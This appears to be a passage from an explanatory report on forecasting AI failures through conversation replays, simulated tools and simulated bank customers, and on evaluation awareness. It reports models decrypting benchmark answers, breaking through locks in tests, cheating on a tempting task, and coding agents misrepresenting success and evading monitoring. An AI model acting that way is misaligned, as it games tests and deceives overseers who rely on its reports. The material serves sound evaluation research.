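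On average, the errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of failure as for the others. These six mostly involve tools or longer tasks, and one example is falsely promising to keep working in the background. About two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and in 3% the user typed only a greeting. People in 2023 seldom asked a chat model to carry out a long task, so WildChat has few such conversations to replay.

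An outsider also can't usually see a model's full reasoning. Without it, the average error for types of failure involving dishonesty and similar misbehaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold in the main study, though this difference could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that accuracy fell most for concealed uncertainty, where the grader needs to know what the model thought before it answered.

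Researchers can use public conversations to compare models from different developers. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of those models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes situations. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because the WildChat results indicate something about serious misbehaviour or because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect everyday faults. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Repeating the comparison with a different judge hardly changed the order, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

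### Tests that a model can recognise

Unlike an invoice reader, a chat model may behave differently in tests than in real use because it can notice signs that it is being tested. This is called evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (March 2026) described a blatant case. BrowseComp tests how well a model can find obscure information on the web, and in some runs Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

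To measure how recognisable different tests are, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional tests as tests. These included tests of mathematics, coding and honesty, and some were private. It labelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests and, as OpenAI reports, 5.1% of replayed ones.

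The model mostly relied on obvious signs of a test, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from people trying out the model or doing homework.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise think about being tested, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for "metagaming", meaning any thought about who might be checking its work and how. They found it in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of the runs in two groups of tests for scheming and reward hacking. Replays were close to real use on this measure too. This is unsurprising, because everything the model reads in a replay before it replies comes from a real user's conversation.

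### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

In November 2026, OpenAI found that all six models it studied succeeded less often in safety tests than in comparable real situations. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examines agents on long tasks in which they come across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and have to decide how to respond. The result is the opposite of the usual worry, which is that a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being observed, so that tests make it look safer than it is.

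One possible reason is that the tests were harder, since no real situation matches a test exactly. But Hsu and Arnesen also experimented with what they told the models about the test. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but success rose substantially when they stated the test's correct objective and fell substantially when they stated a wrong one. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often misstated the objective.

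Suppose an agent finds a locked folder while fixing a program in a test. If it assumes that the test measures programming skill, it may treat the lock as part of the puzzle and break in. It may have no reason to treat a lock on a real customer's files that way. A low score on such a test would then partly reflect how well the agent guessed what the testers wanted.

A small experiment with a newer model gave a different result. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes a task designed to tempt a model into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, and adding one line to the prompt reduced this to 7%. The same line reduced cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The work covers a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line also said that the benchmark "measures agent behaviour", which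 gives away part of the objective, so the result may not contradict Hsu and Arnesen's.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic also examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity during its safety audits. In 43% of the transcripts, Anthropic connected the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In the post, cheema objects that Anthropic gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect. Without those, readers can't adjust the audit's results. The two experiments above suggest that the direction could differ between models, so a developer can't safely treat a test score as either a best case or a worst case.

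### Simulated tools for agents

Replays are more difficult with agents. A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task to read files, run programs or send requests over a network, and the results depend on the state of those systems at the time. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses.

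They tried this on about 120,000 recorded tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex with GPT-5.4, which they replayed with GPT-5.5. To make the invented responses realistic, they gave the simulating model four aids:

- the record of the original task, so that an identical request gets an identical response, including any failures
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, on which it can actually run commands
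- a searchable collection of past tool requests and responses
- access to network services that lets it read but not change anything

A separate model saw a real and a simulated version of the same work and tried to pick out the real one. Without the aids, it chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it chose the simulated version 49.5% of the time, so it could no longer tell them apart. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself, the failure rates were close to those in its real work. This is a more direct check, because the forecast depends on failure rates in the replays matching those in real work.

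These conditions are favourable, because the tasks came from a single company and only from cases where it had the complete state of the code. The first of the aids is also less useful when the new model takes a very different approach from the old one, because the record then contains no similar requests. The simulation therefore has the least information when a new model does something unexpected, which is what a developer most wants to learn about.

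Outsiders have less data to replay, although a collection of coding sessions called SWE-chat is now public. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions from SWE-chat and the research organisation Transluce. Severe cases of misrepresenting success and of evading monitoring each occurred in around 2% of sessions. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it couldn't convert. Zhang did not replay the sessions with a new model, but failures this common would show up in a replay of even a thousand sessions.

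### Synthetic customers at a bank

A customer-service agent raises a further problem, because the customer's next message depends on the agent's last one. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) simulated the customers as well as the tools. Most of the team work for Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, and two work for Guardrails AI, which makes the simulator, Snowglobe. Snowglobe creates customers with different aims and ways of writing, who hold full conversations with the agent. A language model generates simulated responses from the bank's systems.

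To check the simulator, the researchers compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four versions of an agent that handles card deliveries. The simulated customers wrote far more than real ones. In 89% of real conversations the customer wrote at most 50 words in total, compared with 22% of simulated ones. Seven of the bank's experts, who saw only the text, correctly sorted 77 of 100 conversations into real and simulated.

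The failure scores were more useful. Ranking the four versions by simulated failures gave the same order as in real use, except that the middle two were swapped. A simpler simulator, made by prompting a language model directly, ranked the best version last. But for one version, the simulated and real failure scores differed by 12 points, so Nubank couldn't have used the simulation to forecast how often its agent would fail. The ranking isn't strong evidence either, because it covers only four versions.

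Alcobaça and colleagues use the simulator to decide which changes to test with real customers. In over 16,000 simulated conversations, they screened 29 configurations of a card-management agent, most of them built on freely downloadable models. The one they chose, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, failed to retrieve the right status information in 35.2% of conversations, compared with 2.4% for the model then in use. They revised its instructions to reduce these failures before testing it with customers. In the live trial, the share of customers who finished without asking for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points, and satisfaction did not change significantly.

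An earlier trial showed a bigger improvement, a 37-point rise in a customer satisfaction score. But that trial compared the card-management agent with the older delivery agent, which handled fewer kinds of request, so the simulator can't explain the whole rise.

The simulation does not run the bank's real systems. If the agent asks for a replacement card, the simulator returns a message that one is on its way, so the test cannot show whether the real system would have sent two. It also does not test delays, stored data or other side effects.

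### Failures too rare to appear in a replay

A replay can find only failures that occur in the sampled conversations. OpenAI puts the practical limit in its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 1 million replays. A developer would need about 30 million replays for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the failure is a model helping someone build a weapon, once in 10 million may still be too often for a service with more than a billion users.

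Williams and colleagues suggest a stratified sample, like the insurer's extra faxes, as a partial remedy. Suppose 1 in 100,000 conversations is about one sensitive subject, and the failure happens only in 1% of those conversations. That is again one failure in 10 million conversations overall. But if the developer replays 300 conversations about that subject, there is a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. This works only if the developer knows which subject to choose and has enough recorded conversations about it.

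Replayed conversations won't include examples of dangers that come from something only the new model can do. For example, users don't ask a chat model to run a laboratory robot until it can, so replaying last month's conversations would not reveal how the new model handles that request. For such cases, and for deliberate attacks, developers still need people to write difficult tests by hand.

Developers can build these tests from real failures. In an account of its long-running agents, OpenAI says it paused internal use of a new model after several incidents and turned the failures into adversarial tests. Improvements on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. OpenAI also advises that tests should have the same mix and length of tasks as real use, because its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks.

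By December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) listed deployment simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits. Outsiders may soon be able to judge some of those tests. In November, Transluce agreed to place staff at OpenAI for six weeks to examine how well the company's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to make its findings public.
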